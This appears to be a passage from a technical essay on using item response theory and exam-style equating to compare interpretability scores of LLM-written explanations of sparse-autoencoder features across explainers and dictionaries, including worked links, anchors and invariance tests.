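The estimated baseline μ was −1.90. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a skill of 0.53 as a reader and a clarity of 1.07 as a writer. The predicted chance that Phi-4 recovers its own expression is therefore σ(−1.90 + 0.53 + 1.07 − 0.1), or 40%, for an expression of median difficulty (0.1), and 18% for a hard one (1.2).

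The estimates had standard deviations of 1.93 for writers, 1.00 for expressions and 0.98 for readers. Including the expressions reduced the log-loss (a measure of prediction error) from 0.44 to 0.38. If feature explanations behaved the same way, the choice of explainer would matter about twice as much as the feature or the scorer.

That conclusion depends heavily on which models are included, and the panel ranges from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to frontier systems. Among the four frontier models, the published writer estimates have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the reader estimates 0.06, both well below the 1.00 for expressions. A researcher choosing among strong explainers can therefore expect most of the variation to come from the features. The writer term also reflects how well models followed the rules, because any story problem that contained mathematical notation counted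 as a failure for every reader. The smallest model broke that rule in 80% of its attempts.

The additive model also misses a clear pattern in the data. It gives GPT-5 a slightly higher writer rating than Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.22 versus 2.10), so it predicts a small advantage for GPT-5 with every reader, but the actual success rates do not match that prediction.

| Reader | Haiku 4.5 writes | GPT-5 writes |
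|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.1% | 39.0% |
| Phi-4 | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 91.3% |

Weak readers do better with Haiku's problems, and strong readers do better with GPT-5's. Similarly, an explainer that writes precise but complicated explanations could score well with a strong scorer and poorly with a weak one. A study with only one scorer would not reveal this.

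Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) fitted a similar statistical model to human responses in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They showed 796 participants explanations of two models that predict rental prices and asked which model was more accurate. Their statistical model included an ability for each person and an easiness for each item, plus terms for the type of explanation and other conditions. Items differed more than people did, which agrees with the frontier-model figures above.

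Dinu and colleagues also included a placebo, with random numbers in place of an explanation. Participants who saw it were right on 54.8% of trials, rather than the expected 50%, and on 60.2% in one of the two versions of the data. The researchers suspect that these participants picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer for six of the ten items in that version. Even a balanced test can therefore have a baseline above 50% if its items contain cues to the answer, such as the marked tokens that a counting rule used in fuzzing.

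### Verdicts that share an explanation

Item response models assume that answers are independent given ability and difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks violate this assumption. Verdicts on feature explanations almost certainly violate it too, because all the verdicts on a feature depend on the same explanation. If the explainer writes "belt" for a feature about the idiom "under someone's belt", the scorer will make the same mistake on every passage about clothing. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the scorer also judges five passages in a single prompt, so one verdict can influence the next.

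When n verdicts have an average correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 verdicts correlated at 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. More passages don't help, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At an accuracy of 0.75, the standard error of the score is 0.20 instead of the 0.04 that independent verdicts would give.

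The correlation of 0.2 is illustrative and probably pessimistic. It implies that when the same explainer rewrites its explanation of a feature, the accuracy typically differs from its average by about 0.19. If the standard deviation of accuracy across rewritten explanations were 0.05, the correlation would be 0.013 and the effective number would be 43.

The random explanations give a rough estimate of the correlation between verdicts. The interquartile range of their fuzzing scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.09, whereas 200 independent guesses would give at most 0.035. The 200 verdicts therefore carried about as much information as 30 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. Real explanations of the right feature may behave differently, but even this small correlation removes most of the benefit of a long test.

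In Suau and colleagues' data, 73.6% of the failed attempts to recover an expression involved story problems that none of the sixteen readers could decode. Each of these story problems produced sixteen failures, and a model that treats them as independent will make its estimate of the expression's difficulty look far more precise than it is.

A better model gives each explanation its own term. For the r-th explanation that explainer e writes for feature i,

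$$P_{eirs} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\theta_e + \gamma_s - b_i + u_{eir}), \qquad u_{eir} \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

The term u captures chance variation in an explanation's wording, so the model no longer counts one lucky explanation as 100 separate successes. If each explainer writes only one explanation per feature, u also captures any particular weakness of that explainer on that feature. Separating these two effects requires several explanations for at least some pairs of explainer and feature.

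### More than one kind of difficulty

A single number for difficulty makes sense only if features that are hard on one test are also hard on the others. Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 explanations: fuzzing, detection, simulation, embedding and surprisal. The embedding score tests whether the explanation's vector, from a small language model, is closer to the vectors of passages where the feature fires than to those of passages where it doesn't. Surprisal tests whether the explanation helps a language model predict the text of passages where the feature fires more than it helps with other passages. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores.

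| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Simulation correlates at 0.75 with fuzzing but at only 0.15 with surprisal. Noise alone could explain a low correlation, but it can't easily explain this pattern. If one underlying quality produced all the scores and their errors were independent, each correlation would be a product of two numbers, one for each test, and the following products would be equal:

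$$r_{\text{sim,fuzz}}\; r_{\text{emb,surp}} = r_{\text{sim,emb}}\; r_{\text{fuzz,surp}}$$

The left side is 0.75 × 0.79, or 0.59, and the right side is 0.28 × 0.30, or 0.08. Noisier tests would lower both sides by the same factor. In a principal component analysis of the table, the first component explains 62% of the variance and the second explains 24%. The second component separates simulation and fuzzing, which depend on individual tokens, from embedding and surprisal, which depend on whole passages. Detection falls between the two groups.

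Simulation and embedding scores also disagree on individual features. One explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer correctly picked out words such as "plus". It scored 0.43 on embedding, since sentences with "plus" can be about anything. Another, about words that indicate movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. The passages tended to mention movement, but the scorer picked the wrong words in them.

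A weak scorer accounts for part of the disagreement. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised the correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75 and with surprisal from 0.02 to 0.10. The large difference between the two correlations remained.

Tests of a feature's effects fit this scale even less well, since features with low fuzzing scores tend to do slightly better on them. Fitting both kinds of test with a single difficulty per feature would require negative discrimination for one of them, meaning that better explainers do worse on that test.

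It would therefore be more sensible to estimate a separate difficulty for each task and then check how closely the estimates agree. Takayama and Shimizu fitted a separate model for each MMLU subject for this reason. The gain in prediction may be modest. When Truong and colleagues gave each language model a separate ability for every benchmark instead of one overall, the average AUROC on held-out answers rose from 0.83 to 0.87. But researchers comparing dictionaries need to know whether one dictionary's features are hard to locate in a sentence or hard to associate with a topic, and they couldn't tell this from a single difficulty.

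### What difficulty absorbs

The name "feature difficulty" suggests a property of the feature. In the model, b is whatever lowers the scores of all the explainers on that feature. When every explainer faces the same test, this includes the choice of passages and the wording of the scoring prompt:

$$b_i = b_i^{\text{feature}} + b_i^{\text{passages}} + b_i^{\text{prompt}}$$

A feature will look hard if its firing passages all happen to come from the weakest part of its activity range, and easy if its random negatives are easy. Scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* had a low ICC across draws of passages, so the passages may contribute a large part of b. Adding explainers can't correct for this, so researchers would have to score the same features again on new passages and give each set of passages its own term. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026)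 shows one way to do this for prompts. Its model has separate parameters for each version of a judge's prompt, which separates the effect of the wording from the quality of the text being judged.

An item response model also counts blind spots shared by all the explainers as feature difficulty. If every explainer missed the "Stark" pattern from the random-model experiments, the item response model would rate that feature as hard, though a person might see the pattern at once. Kim and colleagues would classify this as an explainer's failure, because in their method people inspect the passages themselves. An item response model is fitted only to the scores, so its difficulty estimates show only how hard a feature is for the explainers in the study.

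Estimates of explainer ability have a similar problem. In the data of Kim and colleagues, Llama received 20 passages drawn from the whole range of each feature's activity, while the explanations by GPT-4o mini and Gemini came from Neuronpedia, which had prepared its examples differently. An ability estimated from those scores would describe the combination of a model, a prompt and a way of choosing examples. *Model or Scaffold?* addresses the same ambiguity in coding agents by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold, the software around it. An equivalent study of explainers would have to run each model with each prompt.

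Difficulty can also depend on measured properties of the feature. Psychometricians call this an explanatory item response model:

$$b_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \log_{10} d_i + \lambda_2 G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

As in the earlier regression on density, d is the feature's density and G marks the larger dictionary. The coefficient λ₂ estimates how much harder the larger dictionary's features are at equal density, after allowing for differences between explainers. Because λ₂ is estimated from thousands of features, it can be fairly precise even when the difficulty estimate for each feature is not. It would still include any effect of differences between the two dictionaries' test passages. If each dictionary had its own explainer, the regression could not separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the explainer.

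## Linking scores from different dictionaries and explainers

Suppose one group scores dictionary A with explainer X, and another scores dictionary B with explainer Y. To compare the dictionaries, researchers need a link between the two runs, such as an explainer that described both dictionaries or some features that both explainers described. Examination boards have established methods for building such links, and much of what they do applies here. A link can remove the advantage of a better explainer, but it can't show whether a dictionary scored higher because its features are simpler or because its test was easier.

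### What equating requires

Exam boards write several versions, or forms, of the same exam so that pupils can't learn the questions in advance. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the practice to an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. No two forms are equally hard, so boards convert the scores on one to the scale of another. Under Frederic Lord's definition, the strictest, scores are equated only if it is "a matter of indifference" to every test-taker which form they take (quoted in *IRT Equating Methods*, Cook and Eignor, 1991).

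Moses lists six requirements, drawn from earlier work by Holland and Dorans:

- Both forms measure the same thing.
- Test-takers sit them under the same conditions.
- The scores are equally reliable, and highly reliable.
- At any given ability, a test-taker has the same chance of each equated score on either form (equity).
- The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers the board uses to estimate it (population invariance).
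- Converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score (symmetry).

Moses describes these as aspirations that real exams never meet perfectly. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary from the Rasch tradition, treats one item on the list, equal reliability, as a convenience rather than a requirement, and notes that Lord left it out.

Equal reliability matters a good deal for feature explanations. If the verdicts are independent, an explanation with a true accuracy of 0.70 has a 24% chance of scoring 0.80 or more on a test of 20 passages, but only about a 0.1% chance on a test of 200. Published studies use both lengths. A weak explainer is much more likely to score well on the short test, so the scores aren't interchangeable even though both tests are equally hard.

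Cook and Eignor also warn that equating can handle only small differences in difficulty between forms. They say no procedure works well when the tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, and criticise practitioners who expect item response theory to overcome this limit.

Dictionaries correspond to exam forms here, and explainers to pupils. An exam board estimates the difference in difficulty between two forms so that it can adjust pupils' scores for it, whereas a researcher comparing dictionaries wants to know the difference itself.

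### Why simulation and fuzzing scores have a weaker link

Simulation and fuzzing fail the first requirement, because predicting how strongly a feature fires is a different task from judging whether the marked tokens are right. Researchers can still build a conversion table, as testing companies did for the American admissions tests SAT and ACT. Psychometricians call this a concordance. The simplest kind matches the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores:

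$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

A concordance matches the distributions of scores on two tests, but it may predict individual scores badly. If ρ is the correlation between the tests, the best linear prediction reduces the uncertainty about a score by a fraction 1 − √(1 − ρ²), compared with always guessing the average. A concordance reduces it by only 1 − √(2(1 − ρ)). Moses reports a rule from Dorans that a concordance is worth making only if ρ is at least 0.866, where the best linear prediction halves the uncertainty. The correlations that Paulo and colleagues found across 800 explanations are all below 0.866.

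| Pair of tests | Correlation | Reduction from prediction | Reduction from concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing and simulation | 0.75 | 34% | 29% |
| Fuzzing and detection | 0.73 | 32% | 27% |
| Detection and simulation | 0.44 | 10% | −6% |

These are rank correlations, so the percentages are approximate. But converting detection scores to simulation scores this way would be slightly less accurate than guessing the average simulation score for every feature.

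A concordance is also valid only for the population that produced it, which is a serious problem when dictionaries differ in feature density. In the earlier density example, a scorer with a balanced accuracy of 0.945 had a correlation of 0.38 for the smaller Gemma 2 9B dictionary and 0.14 for the larger. A table built on the smaller dictionary would convert 0.945 to about 0.38, which is far too high for the larger one.

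Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, test for this kind of failure by estimating the conversion separately in each subgroup and measuring how far the results lie from the overall conversion. For a researcher with both simulation and fuzzing scores, the natural subgroups would be bands of feature density. It is safer, though, to link only scores from the same method.

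### One panel or shared anchors

The cleanest design has one panel of explainers describe features from every dictionary, with the same scorer and the same kind of test. Each explainer's ability then cancels:

$$(\theta_e - b_A) - (\theta_e - b_B) = b_B - b_A$$

When exams use this design, pupils who sit two papers get tired, or learn something from the first that helps with the second. Neither problem arises with a language model that starts afresh on every feature. Scoring is also cheap. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, scoring 500 features by detection costs about $3, not counting writing the explanations. If both dictionaries are public, there is little reason to use a more elaborate design.

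Sometimes a single panel cannot describe every dictionary. A company may have retired the explainer behind an older set of scores, as Google did with one of the scorers in Chen's study, or a laboratory may publish scores but not the dictionary. Different panels can then describe different dictionaries, linked by anchors, which are features that both panels have described. Moses calls the equivalent exam design "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". It requires stronger assumptions than a single panel does, mainly that the differences between the panels on the anchors are representative of their differences on other features.

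Anchors are used to measure how much better one explainer is than another, so they can be features from any dictionary, not just the two being compared, as long as both explainers have described them and the descriptions were scored with the same test. Kim and colleagues have published scores for three explainers on the same 16,384 features. A researcher could place a fourth explainer on the same scale by running it on a few hundred of those features with the same prompts, scorer and passages.

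Two studies usually have too few features in common by chance to link their scores. Even if Puri et al. and Boggust et al. used the same 16,384-feature dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, we would expect their samples to share only about six features.

### A worked link

Suppose explainer X scores 0.866 on dictionary A and explainer Y scores 0.750 on dictionary B, so A looks better. Both explainers have also described the same anchors, on which X scores 0.940 and Y scores 0.811. The table also gives each score in logits (ability minus difficulty), using the formula with a guessing floor of one half.

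| Explainer | Dictionary A | Anchors | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.866 (1.0) | 0.940 (2.0) | – |
| Y | – | 0.811 (0.5) | 0.750 (0.0) |

The anchors are equally hard for both explainers, so X's ability is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 logits above Y's. The difference between the dictionaries is then

$$b_B - b_A = (\theta_Y - 0.0) - (\theta_X - 1.0) = 1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$$

Dictionary B is easier than A by 0.5 logits, so A's higher score came from its better explainer, X. The model also predicts scores for the two pairings that were not measured, about 0.91 for X on B and about 0.69 for Y on A.

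Choosing B over A raises the score by about half a logit. The median fuzzing score rose by about the same amount when Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the explainer, if their figure for the smaller model is right.

Subtracting raw scores would give the same winner here but understate the margin. X leads Y by 0.129 on the anchors, and subtracting that from A's score leaves 0.737, only 0.013 below B's. The maximum score of 1 limits X's lead on the anchors, so too little is subtracted from A's score.

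The example assumes that all features in a dictionary are equally hard. Real features vary in difficulty, which distorts any conversion of an average score. Suppose half of a dictionary's features are 2 logits harder than its mean and half are 2 logits easier. An explainer whose ability is 1 logit above the mean would average 0.805, which converts to 0.45 logits instead of 1. A real analysis should therefore fit the model to individual feature scores and then average the difficulties.

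The precision of the link also depends on the number of anchors and the noise in their scores. Suppose each explainer's score on an anchor varies by about 0.1 because of chance differences in the explanation and the passages. With 20 anchors, the standard error of X's 1.5-logit lead is about 0.46, so the finding that B is easier by 0.5 logits would be weak evidence of a real difference. With 200 anchors, the standard error falls to about 0.15. Most of the error comes from X, because its anchor scores are close to the maximum, where a small change in score is a large change in logits.

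Exam boards commonly use at least 20 anchor questions, or 20% of the test, but thousands of pupils answer each one. Cook and Eignor give 2,500 to 3,000 pupils per question as typical for the SAT. A link between two explainers needs many more anchors because the only test-taker on each side is the explainer itself.

Scoring more features from A and B would not reduce this error, because a mistake in the link shifts the score of every feature in a dictionary by the same amount. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn of a similar problem in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, where a faulty conversion can affect every examinee's score. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If one set of anchors links A to B and another links B to C, each with a standard error of 0.15, the comparison of A with C has a standard error of about 0.21. Between 1994 and 2016, the SAT limited this kind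 of drift by linking each new form to four old ones.

### Putting separate calibrations on one scale

With several explainers on each side, researchers can fit an item response model to each run separately. The two fits will give different values for the anchors because each has its own origin and, if the model includes discrimination parameters, its own unit. For the Rasch model, where only the origin differs, Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 common questions whose average difficulty is 0.76 in one run and 0.43 in the other. Adding 0.33 to every difficulty and ability in the second run puts both runs on one scale. The worked link used the same method, with a constant of 1.5.

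The mean-sigma method also adjusts the unit. It chooses a slope and an intercept that give the anchors the same mean and standard deviation in both runs. In Cook and Eignor's example the standard deviations are 1.06 and 0.97, so

$$b^* = \frac{1.06}{0.97}\,(b-0.43)+0.76 = 1.09\,b+0.29$$

A difficulty of 1.20 in the second run becomes 1.60 on the scale of the first. Abilities are converted in the same way, and discriminations are divided by 1.09. The guessing floor does not change, because it is a probability and not a point on the ability scale.

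Noise can bias this method. Suppose the anchors' true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 in both runs, but a strong panel estimates each one with an error of 0.24 and a weak panel with an error of 0.78. The observed standard deviations are then 1.03 and 1.27. Mean-sigma would multiply the weak panel's difficulties by 0.81, although the correct slope is 1.

Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed comparing predicted scores instead of difficulties. Their method chooses the slope A and intercept B that make the two runs agree as closely as possible on the total expected score over the anchors, across a range of abilities θ_q:

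$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_q\Bigl[\sum_{i} P(\theta_q;\,a_i,\,b_i)-\sum_{i} P\bigl(\theta_q;\,a'_i/A,\;A\,b'_i+B\bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

The parameters with primes come from the run whose scale is changing. The Stocking–Lord method is much less sensitive to extreme estimates. Suppose a feature that is almost impossible to explain has a difficulty of 6 in one run and 9 in the other. An explainer of average ability should score almost 0.5 on it either way, so the feature hardly affects the Stocking–Lord result. In a set of 20 anchors, however, it would shift the difference between the mean difficulties by 0.15.

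Joint calibration avoids the conversion by fitting one model to all the data, with a single difficulty for each anchor. It makes better use of noisy data because precise scores automatically count for more, and it suits a study with few explainers. But it can hide a bad anchor. Separate fits give two difficulty estimates for every anchor, and plotting one against the other shows which anchors don't fit. A researcher who uses joint calibration should look for these anchors in the differences between observed and predicted scores.

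### What can serve as an anchor

The best anchor is a feature from one dictionary that both the old and new explainers have described, with both descriptions scored on the same test passages. If the old explainer is no longer available and never described any of the features the new one did, researchers have to treat similar features from different dictionaries as if they were the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how often two dictionaries have similar features when they differ only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each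 time.

Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. A 30% overlap would still supply thousands of anchors, but they would not be typical features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M and found that features shared with more of the other dictionaries had higher detection scores on average. The features that fired most often also tended to be shared, while the rarest tended to be unique to one dictionary.

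Exam boards want anchors to resemble the whole test in content and average difficulty. If the Rasch model held exactly, unrepresentative anchors would not bias the link, because X would lead Y by the same 1.5 logits on easy features as on hard ones. In practice the lead may vary. In the worked link, B is easier than A only if X's lead is more than 1 logit on the features in A and B. If X leads by 1.5 logits on the easy, shared features but by 0.8 on ordinary ones, A is easier by 0.2 logits, although the link shows B as easier.

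Easy anchors are also imprecise. In Paulo and Belrose's examples, a shared feature for adverbs of frequency scored 0.94 in one dictionary and 0.99 in the other. The test had 200 passages, so a score of 0.99 means two mistakes. A third mistake would lower the feature's value from 3.9 logits to 3.5.

Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing matched features whose scores and densities resemble those of the whole dictionary. But no selection of matched features can show how the explainers compare on kinds of feature that never have a match. Some unmatched features can be explained well. One that fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87, although its closest partner in the other dictionary was unrelated.

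Matching becomes harder as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features fell as they added features or allowed more active features per token. When one dictionary is larger than the other, a match may also be only partial. Because of feature absorption, two "Asia" features may point in nearly the same direction even though only one fires on India. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features that similar can easily differ in this way. A better test would be to run both dictionaries on the same text and accept a pair only if the two features fire on mostly the same tokens.

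**Different layers.** Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single dictionary on the activations of every layer, so each feature has the same weights throughout the model. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones. Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at several layers, but on any single token a feature was often active at only one. The overlap between layers was greater in larger models. These shared features may therefore be imperfect anchors for linking scores, since a feature may fire on different text at layers 5 and 15 and be harder to explain at one of them.

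Matching features across layers with ordinary dictionaries may also depend on how the dictionaries were initialized. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think another group's success in matching features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. Features may resemble each other partly because they had the same starting point, so a matching method that works on Gemma Scope could fail on dictionaries that started from different seeds.

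**Different models.** Two models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity between their features is meaningless. Researchers would have to match features by the text that activates them, and compare words or passages rather than tokens, since the models may tokenize text differently. The matched features would probably be simple ones, such as a feature for percent signs, which would make the anchors even less representative.

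**Artificial features.** A program can create a feature with a known description, such as "fires on the names of months", and mark the matching tokens in ordinary text. Every explainer can then describe that feature from the same passages, whichever dictionary, layer or model the explainer will work on next. Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions to test their metrics, and artificial features could similarly serve as anchors.

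Known descriptions also help separate the scorer's errors from the explainer's. If the scorer gets 0.92 with the correct description, the missing 0.08 is due to the scorer or the test. However, realistic artificial features are hard to make. Real features miss some examples, fire weakly on odd tokens and sometimes combine two patterns. An artificial set should imitate these faults, cover a range of densities and include contextual features as well as single words. Even then, researchers should check that the explainers differ by about the same amount on a sample of real features before relying on the artificial ones.

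### Features that favour one explainer

Every link assumes that a feature has the same difficulty for both explainers. Psychometricians call the general condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give William Meredith's definition in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Applied to explainers, it requires that

$$F(Y_i \mid \theta, g) = F(Y_i \mid \theta)$$

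Here F is the distribution of scores on feature i, θ is ability and g is the group the explainer belongs to, for example models from one company. Once we know an explainer's ability, knowing its group should not help us predict its score on any feature. A feature that violates this condition shows differential item functioning. For example, a feature for a Python idiom might be easy for explainers with a lot of code in their training data and hard for others that are just as good overall.

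Sühr and colleagues argue that scores on tests designed for people don't show human traits in language models, because nobody has established invariance between the two groups. They point out that the same problem arises between models. The benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so an average over all questions favours models that are good at law. Likewise, if most of the anchors concern code, the link will overstate the ability of an explainer that is good at code.

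The standard test for invariance fits the relation between ability and score in each group and compares the slopes and intercepts. This requires a sizeable sample of test-takers in each group. With two explainers, researchers can instead test whole sets of features, using a method from *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models recall local cultural knowledge better in the local language than in English. Models usually understand English better, which hides any such advantage. So they measured the gap in ability between the two languages on questions about local culture, then subtracted the gap on general questions. Across 13 languages and roughly 80 models, models consistently did better in English on the general questions. After the subtraction, the local language had the advantage in 98% of model-language combinations.

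For explainers X and Y, a suspect set of features S and a reference set R, the equivalent calculation is

$$D = (\ell_{X,S}-\ell_{Y,S})-(\ell_{X,R}-\ell_{Y,R})$$

where ℓ is the score in logits after allowing for the floor. Each feature's difficulty cancels within its own set, so D should be zero, apart from noise, if neither set favours an explainer. Take the anchors from the worked link as the reference, where X leads by 1.5. If X scores 0.866 and Y scores 0.811 on features that fire on code, X leads by only 0.5 there. D is then −1.0, which means that the code features favour Y by a whole logit relative to the anchors. Resampling the features many times would show how much of this could be chance.

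The conversion from scores to logits needs to include the floor. Suppose X leads by exactly 1.5 logits on every feature, and the suspect features are 2 logits harder than the anchors. The scores on the suspect set would be 0.75 and 0.59. The ordinary formula, which has no floor, would put X's lead at 1.30 on the anchors and 0.73 on the suspect set. D would then be −0.57, although X's true lead is the same on both sets.

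D measures only a relative advantage, so it will be zero if both sets favour X equally. A researcher who finds a large D must also decide which set gives the right comparison of the explainers, and can't do that with statistics. If dictionary A has many code features and B has few, it would be sensible to link their scores separately for code features and for all other features.

The same split shows how much the result depends on the choice of anchors. Suppose X leads by 1.8 logits on rare anchors and by 1.2 on common ones. B is then easier than A by 0.8 or by 0.2, so the choice changes the size of the difference but not its direction. Moses notes that Kolen and Brennan prefer to compare subgroups directly like this, because a summary such as Dorans and Holland's can hide a disagreement between two subgroups.

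### An easier test looks like an easier dictionary

Linking can't correct for test passages that help every explainer equally. Let δ be the advantage, in logits, that B's test gives to any explainer, compared with A's. The estimate from the link is

$$\hat b_B-\hat b_A = (b_B-b_A)-\delta$$

In the worked link, the left side is −0.5. This could mean that B's features are easier by 0.5 and the two tests are equally hard, or that the features are equally difficult and B's test is easier by 0.5. Both possibilities predict the same scores for X, Y and any other explainer, so a larger panel couldn't distinguish them. The anchors couldn't either, because they show only how X compares with Y.

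Exam boards can adjust for an easier paper without knowing whether its questions cover simpler material or just have implausible wrong answers. A comparison of dictionaries is meant to tell these two causes apart, since a score advantage that comes from the test itself is not evidence about the features.

Easy negatives are a likely source of such an advantage if B's features are rarer. Suppose they raise B's score by 0.03, about the amount calculated earlier for the two Gemma dictionaries when explanations are twice as broad as they should be. Around a score of 0.75, that increase equals roughly a quarter of a logit, or half of B's apparent lead.

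Matched features can reveal some of these problems. An evaluator can have one explainer describe features that exist in both dictionaries, then score each copy with its own dictionary's test. If B's copies score 0.4 logits higher, a difference in the corpus, the choice of passages or the marks probably accounts for most of the 0.5. But the two copies fire at about the same rate, so random negatives are equally easy for both. The check would therefore miss the problem if B's other features were much rarer and had easier negatives. The only remedy is to make the negatives comparable before fitting a model.

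### Linked scales for AI benchmarks

Researchers have already linked benchmarks for language models, where no model has a score on every benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used the item response model with discrimination but no guessing floor, so each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. They fitted all these parameters jointly and fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. To make sure the benchmarks were connected, they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

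A link between published explanation scores would look much like the one Ho and colleagues built, with explainers in place of models and dictionaries in place of benchmarks. Their work shows that a table with many missing scores can be enough if the overlaps are good. But they had 179 models, while most studies of feature explanations have only one or two explainers.

Two of their difficulties would probably also arise when linking explanation scores. They think they overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Dictionaries that nearly always score close to 0.5 would have the same problem. Using a single number for each model also hid some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a multimodal one, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.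 Explainers from different companies could differ in the same way on features for code.

Ho and colleagues fitted average scores because results for individual questions were often unavailable. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. An analysis of dictionaries could avoid this by using the scores of individual features, which researchers can publish easily.

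*GIM* shows how individual questions might serve as permanent anchors. It estimated the difficulty of 820 questions from 53 model configurations and then froze the estimates, so that anyone can place a new model on the scale without refitting. To test this, it removed one configuration at a time, re-estimated the difficulties without it, and scored the removed configuration using the new estimates. No configuration's estimated ability moved by more than 0.063 logits. A public bank of features with frozen difficulties could serve new explainers in the same way, though it would first need a much larger panel than any study has used.

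The benchmark also provides a realistic estimate of how much a link depends on the choice of anchors. The researchers designed its 615 public questions and 205 private ones to be equivalent, but a model's ability typically differed between the two sets by 0.13 logits, and for one model in twenty by about 0.45 or more. Matched features from two dictionaries are unlikely to agree better than that, so a linked difference of 0.1 or 0.2 logits between dictionaries would be weak evidence of a real difference.

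The private questions are meant to detect models that have trained on the public ones. A bank of anchor features would need a private part too, because explanations on public sites such as Neuronpedia can end up in training data. If explainer Y was trained on good explanations of the anchors, the link will overestimate its ability and make the dictionary it describes look harder to explain than it is.
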